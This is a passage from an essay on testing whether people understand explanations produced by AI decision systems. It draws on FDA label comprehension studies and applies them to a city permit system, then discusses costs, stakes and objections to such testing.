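American drug regulation offers a more concrete model. When a medicine becomes available without a prescription, buyers may have no doctor to tell them how to use it, so the label has to be enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore often expects the manufacturer to run a label comprehension study. Its 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, describes how to run one.

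The manufacturer first identifies the most important messages on the label, such as who should not take the medicine. Before testing, it sets a target for how many people must understand each message, with higher targets where a mistake could do more harm. Participants read the label and apply it to invented situations, such as whether a man who takes a blood thinner can use this painkiller. The study should include people with limited literacy, because a sample of volunteers might otherwise miss them.

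These questions resemble forward simulation, and participants can answer them without taking the medicine. The FDA separately considers whether people correctly decide if the medicine is suitable for them and how they use it when they can take it home. A good comprehension score is therefore not a substitute for observing ordinary use.

The city could test its permit explanations in the same way. It might decide that 80 per cent of applicants must know which condition they failed, and that 95 per cent must know how to appeal, because applicants who miss the deadline lose the right to appeal. The test could include the situation of Maria's neighbour, whose car is registered at his employer's office. The city would recruit people who apply for permits, including some who find official letters hard to read.

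The comparison has limits because a medicine label is the same for every buyer, while an explanation system produces a different text for each decision. A dialogue also varies with each user's questions, so a single study can cover only a sample of cases. The researchers would have to include common cases and also rare ones where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. If a language model writes the replies, they would also have to check a sample for accuracy, since the developer cannot approve every text in advance as a drug manufacturer can.

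### Cost and stakes

Tests on members of the public can be fairly cheap. Baer and colleagues' experiment took its 200 participants roughly 40 hours in total. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $600, though designing the test, obtaining ethical approval and analysing the answers cost much more. Specialists are harder to recruit, and few hospitals could supply two groups of 293 radiologists. Asking 12 radiologists to judge 50 cases each would produce 600 judgments, but these would not be equivalent to judgments from 600 different people.

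A study can cost little per person misled by an explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year and a fifth of them misunderstand what they would have to change. Some of these 4,000 people will reapply without success or give up a loan they could have had. A $40,000 study would cost $10 for each person misled in a single year, and it could help the lender correct the explanation for all later applicants.

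Some uses do not justify the full sequence. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. A system that explains film recommendations could be released after a few informal interviews. A programmer who uses an explanation to find a fault can rerun the program to see whether the repair worked, whereas CK had no comparable way to check the reasons she was given.

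One objection is that testing people would slow research down, and that quick, informal methods have often come before theory in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those methods produced measurable improvements in prediction, whereas explanation research lacks a clear sign of progress. Their reply is strongest for systems that are about to affect people. A researcher with ten early ideas can reasonably use formal measures to discard most of them and test only the rest with people.

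Another objection is that AI models change so often that a study may be out of date by the time it appears. Keeping the parts that users see separate from the model reduces this problem. If the city replaces only the program that reads application forms, it can repeat the software check and keep its comprehension results, provided the explanations stay the same. If it changes the rule about where a car must be registered, it has to test whether applicants understand the new condition, but the proof that the dialogue terminates may still hold.
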